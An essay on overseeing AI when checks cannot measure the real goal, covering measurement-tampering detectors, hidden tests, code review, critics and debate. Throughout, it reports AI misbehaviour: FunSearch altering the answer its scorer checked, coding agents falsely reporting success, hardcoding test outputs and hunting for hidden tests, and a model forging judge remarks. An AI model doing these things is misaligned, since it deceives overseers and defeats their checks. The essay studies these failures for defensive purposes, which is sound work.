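OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly different theorem from the one in its paper. It has (log log n)² in the exponent where the paper has log log n, so it allows the algorithm more time. The larger exponent still becomes negligible compared with n as n grows, so the weaker theorem also refutes ETH. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, checked the formal statement and found that it correctly states the intended result with the weaker bound.

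Anthropic used AI models to compare its Lean proof with its printed one. Other instances of the models that wrote the Lean proof also reviewed it, but one instance may well repeat another's misreading. Anthropic acknowledged that no machine could check whether the file containing the theorem matched the paper, and it kept that file short so that a reader could check. Totó Busnello, a volunteer, later read both companies' formal statements but did not compare them with the papers.

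Another, less obvious difference was that both Lean proofs counted steps on a theoretical model of a computer, while the papers gave running times for a model of an ordinary one. Carlos Toledo, who was replicating the results independently, pointed out on the day of the announcements that the link between the two models was informal. By 6 November he had reported checks that closed this gap for both companies' results. Novaknown reports that Toledo also listed what people still had to judge, including whether Lean's definition of ETH matches the textbook's, which he described as a matter of reading rather than proof.

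After Lean has checked a proof, a person still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. This is much less work than following the whole proof, and a specialist can do it carefully for one short statement of a famous hypothesis. Checking the statements is harder when results arrive in bulk. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found that 42 per cent came with a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

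### Correct papers whose authors cannot explain them

A result can pass every check even when its authors can't answer questions about it. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, write that AI has made it much easier for people to produce papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the field or why anyone cares. They worry about talks at which the speaker can't answer basic questions.

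Every submission to STOC 2027 needs a 20 to 30 minute video of an author explaining the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides and editing, but a human author must be visible and give the talk. Reviewers may reject a paper because of a poor talk, without considering the paper's technical merits. Other rules limit each author to five submissions and make the papers public under the authors' names. The organisers had received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, or perhaps many more without the new rules. The STOC list has 1,665 submissions.

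In *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow agrees that the video will test whether at least one author understands the paper, and he expects it to discourage people from generating papers with a few prompts. But he worries that judging papers by their videos will hurt authors who aren't native English speakers and may strengthen reviewers' unconscious biases.

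Under this rule, STOC can reject a correct result because nobody explained it well. An overseer who did the same would reject actions like Move 37. A conference has a better reason to do so than an overseer, since it exists partly so that researchers can learn from each other, and they learn little from a speaker who doesn't understand the result. But the video tests the author's understanding and provides little evidence about whether the theorem is true. Someone who only needs to know whether it is true should rely on the proof.

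### Designs that a laboratory can test

In March 2014, the physicist Mario Krenn set a program to design experiments with entangled photons, which are particles of light whose properties are linked. It randomly combined virtual versions of the lasers, crystals and other parts in his laboratory, then used a simulator to calculate the quantum state each setup would produce. When a setup gave an interesting result, the program saved it as a part it could use in later setups.

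Krenn let the program use two crystals, each of which could produce a pair of photons entangled in three dimensions. He explains this using colours, with both photons red, both green or both blue. Two such pairs have 3 × 3 = 9 joint possibilities, so he assumed that nine dimensions was the maximum. A week later, the program had found a setup with ten dimensions.

A result better than its designer thought possible is suspect. This one could easily have come from a bug, because it had been checked only in a simulator that Krenn had written himself. He discussed it for several days with his adviser, Anton Zeilinger, and worked out that the program had rediscovered a technique from a famous experiment by Leonard Mandel in the early 1990s. Krenn had expected each crystal to produce one pair of photons. In the program's design, either the first crystal produced all the photons or the second did,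 and quantum mechanics left both possibilities open at once. The photons could therefore also be entangled in which crystal they came from, and Krenn had not accounted for this in his limit.

Laboratory confirmation came later and concerned a broader idea. Krenn's group generalised the technique and counted the ways of combining one, two, three and four photon sources. The counts were 1, 1, 6 and 6,240, a sequence already known in graph theory, the mathematics of points joined by lines. This link led to new predictions about how photons interfere, and several groups observed some of the predicted effects for the first time in experiments published in 2023. People therefore understood the design before anyone confirmed the predictions that grew out of it, although a laboratory could in principle have built the ten-dimensional setup and measured the photons without the explanation.

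A successful test on a real machine is good evidence about what the instruments measure, but the method may have faults that they don't detect. DeepMind trained an AI controller for a tokamak, a device that uses magnetic coils to confine extremely hot gas, called plasma. On the real machine in Switzerland, the controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the local physicists had not thought possible. It did this partly with coils meant for another purpose, and it put a lot of mechanical strain on the equipment. The physicists agreed that it had found a new control strategy but asked DeepMind not to use it again, because they feared it would eventually break the machine. DeepMind retrained the controller without access to those coils, and it succeeded without the strain.

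The plasma was stable, so the controller's success was real. Nobody had included the machine's condition in the reward, because any engineer would have considered it without being reminded.

### When the check measures the goal itself

A check can replace understanding when it measures the goal itself. For example, the final result of a Go game shows whether the goal of winning was met, and a proof of the right statement settles a mathematical question. The SmartVault's camera doesn't meet this condition, because the owner wants the diamond to be in the vault and the camera shows only whether it appears to be there.

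The same result may meet the condition for one purpose and fail it for another. A theorist who wanted to know whether ETH was true now knows that it is false, but a chip designer who hoped to solve 3-SAT problems faster has gained nothing so far from OpenAI's algorithm. Szeider calculated that even its faster version tries every setting of the variables unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store a problem that large.

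The model must also be unable to alter the check. FunSearch, a DeepMind system that writes programs to solve mathematical problems, worked on cap sets, which are collections of points in a grid with no three on a line. Anyone can check a proposed set by testing every group of three points. FunSearch found valid sets larger than any mathematicians had known. But Dharna and colleagues also report that, according to one of its developers, FunSearch once found the correct answer in the computer's memory, where the scoring program would compare it with FunSearch's output, and changed it to something easier to match. Running the final check on a machine that the model has never had access to prevents this.

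Much of the work people would most like to hand to AI has no check of this kind. AI safety research often concerns models that don't exist yet. A government can see what happened after it followed a policy recommendation, but not what would have happened otherwise. An overseer can check the arithmetic in a model's report on pension reform, confirm that its sources exist and rerun its forecasts. These checks are worth doing, but a report could pass all of them and still recommend a policy that leaves pensioners poorer in thirty years.

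A bad long-term plan can also produce good early results. A company that stops maintaining its equipment, for example, will report higher profits for a while. If a model proposes a strategy that nobody can understand and the first three years go well, the overseer must still decide whether to continue before the outcome that matters is known.

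## Adding measurements the model was not trained against

When no check measures the goal, an overseer can measure the result again in a way that was not used in training. After the four hundred actuator commands, the SmartVault's owner could test the stone in the vault with a jeweller's thermal tester, which distinguishes diamond from glass because diamond conducts heat far better. The SmartVault chose its actions by comparing forecasts of camera footage, so its search did not favour plans that would also fool the tester.

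The measurement must never have affected the model's reward. The model must also be unable to foresee it, because a capable model that expects a thermal test could prepare for one.

### What a second measurement does to the odds

On the hard task, ten million plans include one real success and 100 fakes, so 99 per cent of apparent successes are fake. Suppose the thermal tester catches 90 per cent of the fakes and never rejects a real diamond. Ten fakes and the one real success then pass, so about 91 per cent of the plans that pass are still fakes.

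In general, a check changes the odds that a success is false as follows:

odds after = odds before × (share of fakes that pass / share of real successes that pass).

For the tester, this gives 100 × 0.1 / 1 = 10. If the tester also rejected one real diamond in five, the figure would be 100 × 0.1 / 0.8 = 12.5, and about 93 per cent of the results that passed would be false.

Now the owner adds a scale under the pedestal, which also catches 90 per cent of fakes. How much the scale helps depends on which fakes it misses.

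| Checks on the hard task | Fakes that pass | Real successes that pass | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Camera only** | 100 | 1 | 99% |
| **Camera and tester** | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| **Camera, tester and a scale that fails independently** | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| **Camera, tester and a scale that fails in the same cases** | 10 | 1 | 91% |

An owner who tried the two scales on a random collection of fakes would find that each catches nine out of ten. To tell them apart, the owner needs to try them on fakes that have already fooled the tester. If a scale catches half of those, five fakes remain for each real success, and 83 per cent of the results that pass are false.

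Checks tend to fail together when they share a weak point. Two cameras on one network will both show an old picture if somebody replaces the feed inside the network, so a third camera on that network adds almost nothing. A scale and a thermal tester measure different physical properties, so one trick is less likely to defeat both.

### Finding a measurement that training has not used

Outcomes that arrive late have often not been used in training. If the owner sells the diamond a year later, the buyer's laboratory will examine it, but few developers would wait a year to reward an action. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, expect that overseers will usually have to judge an action within about a week to use the judgement in training. One of their examples is an AI that runs a power plant but might buy electricity and resell it instead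 of generating any, or hack the meters. The plant's fuel bills could reveal either trick at the end of the quarter. The damage may be done by then, so a late measurement is more useful for deciding whether to trust the system again than for preventing harm.

Expert inspection is available sooner but may cost too much to apply to every case. The overseer can instead pick cases at random after the model has finished, so that the model's behaviour can't depend on which ones the expert will inspect. The sample has to be fairly large. If 2 per cent of a model's successes are false, 50 inspections have a 36 per cent chance of finding none of them, and 150 have a 5 per cent chance.

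A rate of that size is realistic. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents and found that the agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2 per cent of them. In one session, an agent removed a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests.

An overseer can use a random sample to estimate how often such successes are false and how many of the false ones the easier checks miss. The sample is much less informative about one unusual night that nobody inspected. Roger and colleagues also point out that inspecting only some cases is a poor defence when a handful of actions could be catastrophic.

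Inspectors can miss things too, so *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in programming tasks and uses software, rather than human inspectors or AI judges, to detect whether a model takes one. The SmartVault's owner could similarly leave the camera's controls in an unlocked cabinet with a hidden seal on the door. A broken seal would be strong evidence of tampering, but an intact one would rule out only tampering through the cabinet.

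### The measurement tampering benchmark

If the owner has several measurements, a clumsy attempt to tamper with them may make them disagree. For example, a SmartVault that hacks one of two cameras produces footage that contradicts the other camera's. Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research asked whether such failed attempts could help detect successful ones, in which every measurement falsely shows a good result.

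They built four datasets. Each has a trusted set, in which the measurements always match the truth, and a larger untrusted set, in which they sometimes don't. Like the overseer with D and x*, a detector can learn from the inputs and measurements in both sets but never sees the true answers for the untrusted one.

| Dataset | Question | Measurements | A fake success |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diamond in a vault** | Is a diamond still in the vault after a short program has run? | The vault's shine, its hardness and its printed contents | A hard rock replaces the diamond, and altered code reports the right shine and contents |
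| **Generated stories** | Will the AI in a story reach its profit target? | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions | The AI forges the website and the records |
| **Text properties** | Does a passage meet the last condition on a list? | Whether a rewritten version contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | Other conditions on the list cause similar rewriting |
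| **Function correctness** | Does a piece of code do what its description asks? | The results of five to ten tests | Code meant to add two numbers doubles the first one, and the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 |

In the vault dataset, one piece of code protects the vault and another tries to rob it, and either may interfere with the measurements. In the story dataset, GPT-4 wrote the stories and supplied both the auditor's findings and the true outcomes, so results on it measure agreement with GPT-4.

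The detection techniques start from a language model trained to predict the measurements. Like the SmartVault's predictor, it may have to work out what really happened, so most of the techniques add a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. They differ mainly in what they train it on:

- *Probing for evidence of tampering* trains the probe to distinguish trusted cases from untrusted cases in which the measurements disagree. The hope is that it will also recognise tampering that left no disagreement.
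- *Dirtiness probing* trains it to distinguish trusted successes from all untrusted apparent successes, on the guess that fakes will look stranger than real ones.
- *Probing after concept erasure* first removes the part of the internal activity that shows whether all the measurements look good, then trains the probe on the trusted set. What it learns from the remainder may be closer to the truth.
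- *Exclusion fine-tuning* adjusts the model itself. It teaches the model to predict whether all the measurements will look good, but leaves out the untrusted cases in which they do, so that the model never learns to count a fake as a success.

For comparison, Roger and colleagues trained one model on the trusted set alone and tested a measurement predictor's own confidence as a detector. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a random real success above a random fake. This score, called AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

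On the vault dataset, probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. Four techniques beat the simple baselines. The paper is inconsistent about how close they came to the ceiling, which was a probe trained on the true answers. On the stories, probing for evidence of tampering did best but scored well below a nearly perfect ceiling, exclusion fine-tuning did badly, and some simple methods tended to rank fakes above real successes. On text properties, probing for evidence of tampering again beat the baselines but did not come close to the ceiling. On function correctness, no technique clearly beat the baselines.

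A likely reason for the weaker results is that disagreement between measurements is weak evidence of tampering in the last two datasets. Wrong code often passes some tests and fails others without tampering. The best technique therefore depends on measurements that nearly always agree when nobody tampers with them.

The share of fakes a detector catches depends on where the overseer sets the cut-off, so a score of 0.93 doesn't mean that it catches 93 per cent of them. Roger and colleagues showed that an overseer can choose a cut-off without knowing which cases are fake. They fitted two bell curves to the scores of the apparent successes in the vault dataset, treated the lower curve as the fakes, and chose a cut-off meant to let 5 per cent of them through. The two best detectors let through 3.8 and 3.5 per cent.

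A strict cut-off also rejects real successes. If the two bell curves were equally wide, a detector with a score of 0.93 that caught 95 per cent of fakes would reject about a third of the real successes. On the hard task, about 88 per cent of the results it passed would still be fake.

The benchmark was the first experimental test of these ideas. It was easy in one important respect, because the researchers made the fakes themselves and no model was trying to evade the detectors. The language models were also small, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. Even a perfect detector of this kind would struggle when someone other than the AI attacks the sensors. If a burglar tries to hack the cameras and the SmartVault stops him, the case may look much like successful tampering.

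*Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, by the benchmark's team, argues that tampering should be easier to detect than an overseer's other mistakes, because botched attempts leave evidence. The team acknowledged that they had no precise definition of tampering for deciding whether a given dataset had the right structure.

Detectors have since improved, at least on the related problem of finding backdoors, which are behaviours that somebody plants in a model and that a particular trigger sets off. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports scores of 0.98 or more for detecting backdoors in language models. But a planted trigger may be easier to isolate than tampering that a model discovers while pursuing its reward, and these scores don't show that the method would work on the 2023 datasets.

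### Hidden tests for code

Programming provides the best recent evidence on hidden measurements, because developers can write a second set of tests and keep it from the model. In SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues gave coding agents 30 systems to build from scratch, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could run visible tests, each of which covered one feature. The hidden tests combined these features as a real user would and required nothing beyond the specification.

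The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden ones varied widely. The gap between the two pass rates tended to grow with the size of the program. The largest gap was 21 percentage points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on programs over 25,000 lines, where an agent passed every visible test and failed every hidden one.

In the most blatant case, an agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. Instead, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table and wrote a program that looked up the answers. This lookup program passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The search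 that managed the run kept the lookup program because its visible score was higher.

Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, the agent built features that worked alone but not together. One database passed all its visible tests but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones, because the part that grouped records couldn't find columns that another part had brought in. *Countdown-Code* (2026) also distinguishes cheating from ordinary failure, and does not treat passing visible tests and failing hidden ones as proof of cheating. An overseer checking whether the program works can reject it either way, but the cause matters when the overseer decides how far to trust the model's other work.

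The tests also have to stay hidden. Gui found that models looking for answers searched beyond the project's history. Some inspected the database where the version-control software stores old files, and some searched the whole file system for newer source code or hidden tests. A hidden test on the same machine as the model may therefore stay hidden only from models that don't look for it.

### Maintainers' reviews of code

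Even code that passes tests the model never saw may not be good enough to use. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real problems from open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, the model receives the code and a description of the problem, and the tests run after it submits a solution. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

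The maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests, after an adjustment for how strict and inconsistent reviewers are. METR based the adjustment on the maintainers' reviews of 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of those.

Reviewers rejected some changes over style or the project's conventions, and others because they broke other code or didn't fix the problem. The half that failed review therefore includes many changes that worked, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. The models also couldn't respond to feedback, as human contributors normally can. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better.

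The tests rarely rejected good work. Maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid solution, so a failed test was much stronger evidence than a passed one.

Newer benchmarks combine both kinds of check. Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, built FrontierCode, a set of 150 tasks, with help from more than 20 maintainers. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the benchmark grades each change with hidden tests and with maintainers' criteria for behaviour, damage to existing features, style and conventions. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports a false positive rate 81 per cent lower than that of SWE-Bench Pro, an earlier benchmark.

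Ordinary human review is less thorough. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) examined AI-written changes meant to tidy existing code. Developers accepted 73.5 per cent of them, including some that triggered new warnings from a security scanner, with no visible discussion of security. The reviewers may have judged the warnings harmless, but an overseer who counts human approval as an independent check should find out what the reviewer looked at.

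### The debate over adding more sensors

Christiano and colleagues considered protecting the SmartVault with many cameras that watch one another. They thought installing many independent sensors was sensible, but gave two reasons not to rely on them.

Adding sensors has two problems. First, a capable enough planner may defeat them all. Sensors that have stopped every plan so far may not stop the next, more complex one, and the owner has no argument that they will. Second, the arrangement is unstable. The owner bought the SmartVault to keep burglars out, but must keep buying sensors to protect the diamond from the SmartVault itself. Because the system continues to search for plans that fool its owner, a single gap in the sensors could be enough for one to succeed.

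Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explores the possible reply that a sensor only needs to be harder to fool than the task is to do. In the base-rate formula, this means making t smaller than g. Overseers could install many different sensors, have people attack them to find their weaknesses, and use other AI systems to help with both. They could also reject any record that tampering might explain. Some of the most worrying plans involve building another AI to do the tampering, and overseers could watch for that step.

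The same essay gives reasons to doubt that this would be enough. If a sensor reading is whatever ends up in a file in a data centre, an AI that seizes the data centre can write any reading and erase the evidence. Even if the sensors stayed secure, the most capable AI systems would in effect be trying to defeat them, and only the defenders' advantage would stop them. A mistaken assumption or a sudden shock could remove that advantage.

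Hardening has to keep pace with the difficulty of the task. Two independent checks reduce the fakes on the hard task from 100 to one per ten million plans, the same as the number of real successes. If the next burglar is good enough that only one plan in a billion protects the diamond, fakes again outnumber real successes by 100 to 1 with the same sensors. The reply is therefore most convincing for tasks that a model can do honestly without much trouble.

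The number of sensors can also be falsely reassuring, because a model that sets out to defeat them can cause them all to fail at the same time. Roger and colleagues warn that a detector adds little if it tends to fail when an AI attempts to take control. Two sensors that fail independently through wear and bad weather may still fail together if the SmartVault finds a way past both.

The Alignment Research Center also considers the more modest aim of making sensors good enough that no plan fools them by accident. Only a system that was in some sense trying to tamper would then fool them, and its deliberate effort might be easier to detect than the tampering itself. The essay regards this claim about detection as the harder one to establish.

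### When a hidden measurement becomes part of the reward

A developer who finds fakes with a hidden measurement will be tempted to train the model on that measurement. If the SmartVault's developer adds the thermal tester's result to the reward, only the ten fakes that pass the tester will remain after training, just as only the fakes the monitor missed remained after its penalty. The tester then catches none of the model's fakes, so the overseer learns nothing by running it again.

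Other checks may lose their value too. A scale still catches nine of the ten remaining fakes if it fails independently of the tester, but it catches none if it fails in the same cases, even though nobody trained against it. Before training on one measurement, an overseer should therefore have another that doesn't share its weaknesses.

People disagree about how far this problem extends to detectors that read a model's internal activity. In the comments on the benchmark team's follow-up, one reader worried, as with penalties, that a smart enough model will eventually learn not to get caught. Someone on the team's side replied that tampering may look so different inside the model that a fixed detector would keep working. The 2023 experiments don't settle the question, because no model in them was trained against a detector.

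SpecBench offers some evidence from ordinary tests. Zhao and colleagues made the visible tests more like the hidden ones, which they left unchanged, and let the agents work against the visible tests. For the database, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the extra tests helped the agent build something that worked. For the compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, and for several other programs it hardly changed. Better visible measurements can produce better work, especially when the model can do the task and lacked only feedback, but a hidden measurement is still needed.

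*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) rewarded its models using a test system with known loopholes and used a stricter one only to audit the results. A developer can keep the same separation by repairing the visible reward when the audit reveals a fake success, without adding the audit itself to the reward.

Developers can easily lose this separation by accident. If they train twenty versions of a model and release the one with the best audit score, they have used the audit to choose the model, and that version's score is likely to be too high. A measurement that wasn't used in the choice would give a fairer estimate.

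## Explaining the action with the help of other models

A thermal tester can show that a diamond is glass, but an owner who uses one still doesn't know what the four hundred commands were for. If the odds that the action succeeded for the intended reasons remain poor after every available measurement, the overseer can try to understand the plan well enough to judge it. Nobody can do that unaided, so other models have to help.

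The easiest approach is to ask one model to explain the plan and answer questions about it, which researchers call *consultancy*. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), people deciding whether to accept a model's answer are often in this position. In earlier experiments, the adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, and judges did worse with one adviser than with two opposing ones. Many of the human judges' mistakes happened because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. An adviser that can choose its own side may mislead people less often, but the overseer still hears only one side.

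### Splitting the plan into parts

An overseer can replace a question that nobody can answer with several that somebody can. The SmartVault's owner might do it this way:

1. Ask a model for a few claims that together would establish that the diamond is safe. For example, the burglar can't reach the pedestal, nothing else moves the diamond, and the camera shows live footage.
2. Check that the conclusion really follows if all the claims are true.
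3. Give each claim to somebody who can test it. An engineer can find out whether a door will hold without knowing anything about the camera.
4. Split any claim that is still too hard, and repeat.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a related method, in which models work together to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify. The method raised judges' accuracy by 12.9 per cent on average, and by up to 27.5 per cent in some conditions.

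Some parts are hard to check even when they are small. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes a sudoku solver that hands over only part of its solution. Even an overseer who is better at sudoku may be unable to tell whether that part belongs to a full solution, because the solver thought of something the overseer didn't. The overseer can ask for the rest, since anyone can check a completed sudoku. Another of Arbital's examples, a picture of a cat that should contain no hidden message, is harder to check. Someone who finds a message can prove that the picture is bad, but there is no short proof that a picture contains no message.

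The claim that nothing else moves the diamond is like the claim that the picture is clean. An overseer can't confirm that nothing else moves it by looking at a few commands, and needs somebody to search for a command that does.

### Having a second model criticise the first

An overseer can use a second model as a critic by giving it the plan and its explanation, asking for specific faults, and checking each alleged fault before reaching a verdict. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested this on programming problems and logic puzzles, with five pairings of a stronger model and a weaker judge. In three pairings, adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy, which has no critic. Judges accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected right ones about as often as before. The other two pairings showed no benefit.

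In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the criticism. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but an overseer can test for both conditions on past cases with known answers before relying on a critic. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so one good critique may be enough.

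Critics can also help during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model's verdicts as the reward. The judge never saw the correct answers, which the researchers used to measure the results.

Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell. The model learned to insert remarks made to look like the judge's or the critic's own, and by 60 per cent of the way through training it did so in almost every solution. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, whose reward was higher when the judge rejected the solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent when the reward came from the correct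 answers. The critic raised the peak only slightly, but accuracy didn't fall afterwards, which matters more to a developer who can't measure accuracy and so doesn't know when to stop training.

In early trials the critic won on almost every problem by writing at great length, because the judge favoured long criticism. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this, though a critic may need more room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues also told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but its reward favoured attacking them, so it learned to attack them. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge often accepted them. Letting the first model reply helped in that case, so rebuttals may be more useful when the judge is weak.

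### A debate about one SmartVault plan

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two models take turns making short statements, then having a person judge which model gave the most true and useful information. Rewarding the winner encourages each model to expose the other's mistakes.

Suppose the SmartVault proposes its four hundred commands for the night the better-equipped burglar comes. One debater, Alice, argues that the diamond will stay on its pedestal, and the other, Bob, argues that it won't. The owner judges the debate and has an engineer on call.

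Alice explains that most of the commands pump air into the vault until the pressure holds its inward-opening door shut. Bob doesn't dispute this, but he objects to command 212, which replaces the live camera picture with a stored one for two seconds. Alice replies that the pumps need the camera's power at that moment. Bob points out that the pedestal stands on a lift, and that no command locks the lift while the camera is off. The remaining question is whether the lift can take the diamond away in two seconds. The engineer finds that it takes nine seconds, and the owner decides in Alice's favor.

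The owner has approved four hundred commands after checking one fact. This is reasonable if Bob looked for the most damaging objection and found it. If the plan had a worse fault that he missed, the debate would have gone the same way.

A debate changes the odds in the same way as any other check. Suppose that in debates about old plans with known outcomes, the owner accepted 80 per cent of the real successes and 20 per cent of the fakes. On the hard task, where the odds that a success is false start at 100 to 1, the owner's approval would lower them to 25 to 1 (100 × 0.2 / 0.8), so about 96 per cent of the approved plans would still be fakes. If real successes and fakes were equally common before the debate, 20 per cent of the approved plans would be fakes.

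### How well people judge debates

Early experiments gave mixed results. Short debates in 2022 did not help judges answer questions about long texts. Debate did better in 2023 and 2024 when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but some of that advantage came from quoting the text. The gains were smaller when no information was hidden. Most debate experiments in these years also used models that had not been trained to debate, whereas in theory supervision is sure to be accurate only once training has converged, as *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) acknowledges. In 2024, other researchers trained a strong model to write solutions that a small "verifier" model could check, so that the strong model's reasoning would be easier to follow.

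*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between two statements about little-known developments in science and technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that chance could easily explain.

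The improvement is encouraging because about half the participants started with a mistaken view of the topic. But guessing at random would have given 50 per cent accuracy. If the owner judged plans with 57.6 per cent accuracy and made both kinds of mistake equally often, the odds on the hard task would fall only from 100:1 to about 74:1. A weighted vote among several people was more accurate, at 65.3 per cent.

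Replacing the people with models did not reliably help. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance. When panels of similar models discussed a case, a minority with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than a minority with the wrong one did. In more varied panels, minorities with the wrong answer switched more often.

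Good debating can also persuade a judge without bringing them closer to the truth. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 369 people judged debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, padding, fallacies or a slanted early framing. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right, with a plausible range of 2.9 to 14.2 points. The researchers kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so a typical trick may have less effect, but a debater trained to win would also keep the tricks that worked.

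### As the models pull ahead of the overseer

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight depends on the gap in ability. They used Elo ratings, a scoring system from chess. If an overseer has rating G at some game and its opponent has rating H, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal ratings give a 50 per cent chance of winning, a deficit of 200 points gives 24 per cent, and a deficit of 400 gives 9 per cent. A model's rating at a particular game can differ from its general ability. The researchers therefore had many models play four games, as overseer and as opponent, and compared the results with general ratings from a public chatbot ranking.

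They then estimated how likely oversight was to succeed when the strongest model was 400 points above the original overseer in general ability. They had a trusted model oversee a slightly stronger one, which oversaw a stronger one still, and chose the best number of links in this chain for each game.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| **Debate** | Pick the debater with the right answer | 51.7% |
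| **Mafia** | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| **Backdoor code** | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| **Wargames** | Stop an AI escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the other games, but a judge who picked a side at random would score 50 per cent, while random players almost never win the others. Success generally fell further as the gap widened. A chain helps only if every link succeeds, so three links that each succeed independently 80 per cent of the time would all succeed only 51 per cent of the time.

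More hopefully, on most of the question sets, stronger models were better at judging debates but no better at misleading the judge. In the code game, greater strength helped attackers more than reviewers, mainly because stronger attackers wrote more backdoors that worked, not because they hid them better. The researchers told the models to play these roles, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the direction of the results is more informative today than the percentages. The results suggest that an overseer should use the strongest helpers that can be trusted and keep each gap small.

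### What debate can settle in principle

The theory of debate gives much more reason for optimism. In a board game with ten possible moves at each turn and twenty turns left, there are 10²⁰ ways to continue, so no judge could examine them all to find out whether White can force a win. Two debaters can settle the question by playing. The one who says White can win plays White, and the other plays Black. If White has a winning strategy, an honest debater who knows that strategy will win whatever Black does, and the judge only has to look at the final position.

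Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this. With perfect debaters, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge may need to inspect only very few bits of the transcript. In principle, a person could therefore judge plans far too complex to work through themselves. But these results assume the debaters find their best arguments and the judge makes no mistakes.

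### An argument whose flaw nobody can locate

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano found that real debaters, unlike perfect ones, often don't know where a false argument goes wrong. They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a huge number used as a challenge in cryptography. Simple tests prove that it has smaller prime factors, but finding them is extremely hard. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, and argues that there are none below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't say which without finding a factor.

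A judge might learn to distrust an argument of that shape, but in debates between people about physics, Barnes and Christiano found similar arguments that looked much like honest ones. A dishonest debater can build one by repeatedly choosing a natural-sounding claim that would be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true otherwise. Eventually there are enough false claims to support the wrong answer, or the debater is defending something true, and neither debater knows where the mistakes are.

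Suppose Alice makes one claim about each of the SmartVault's four hundred commands, and the diamond is safe only if all the claims are true. One is false, but Bob doesn't know which. If the owner checks twenty claims at random, there is a 5 per cent chance of finding the false one. An argument with no false claims would always pass this check, so passing it would lower the odds that an argument contains a false claim only slightly, from 100 to 1 to 95 to 1, for example. The owner would have to check 360 claims to have a 90 per cent chance of finding the false one.

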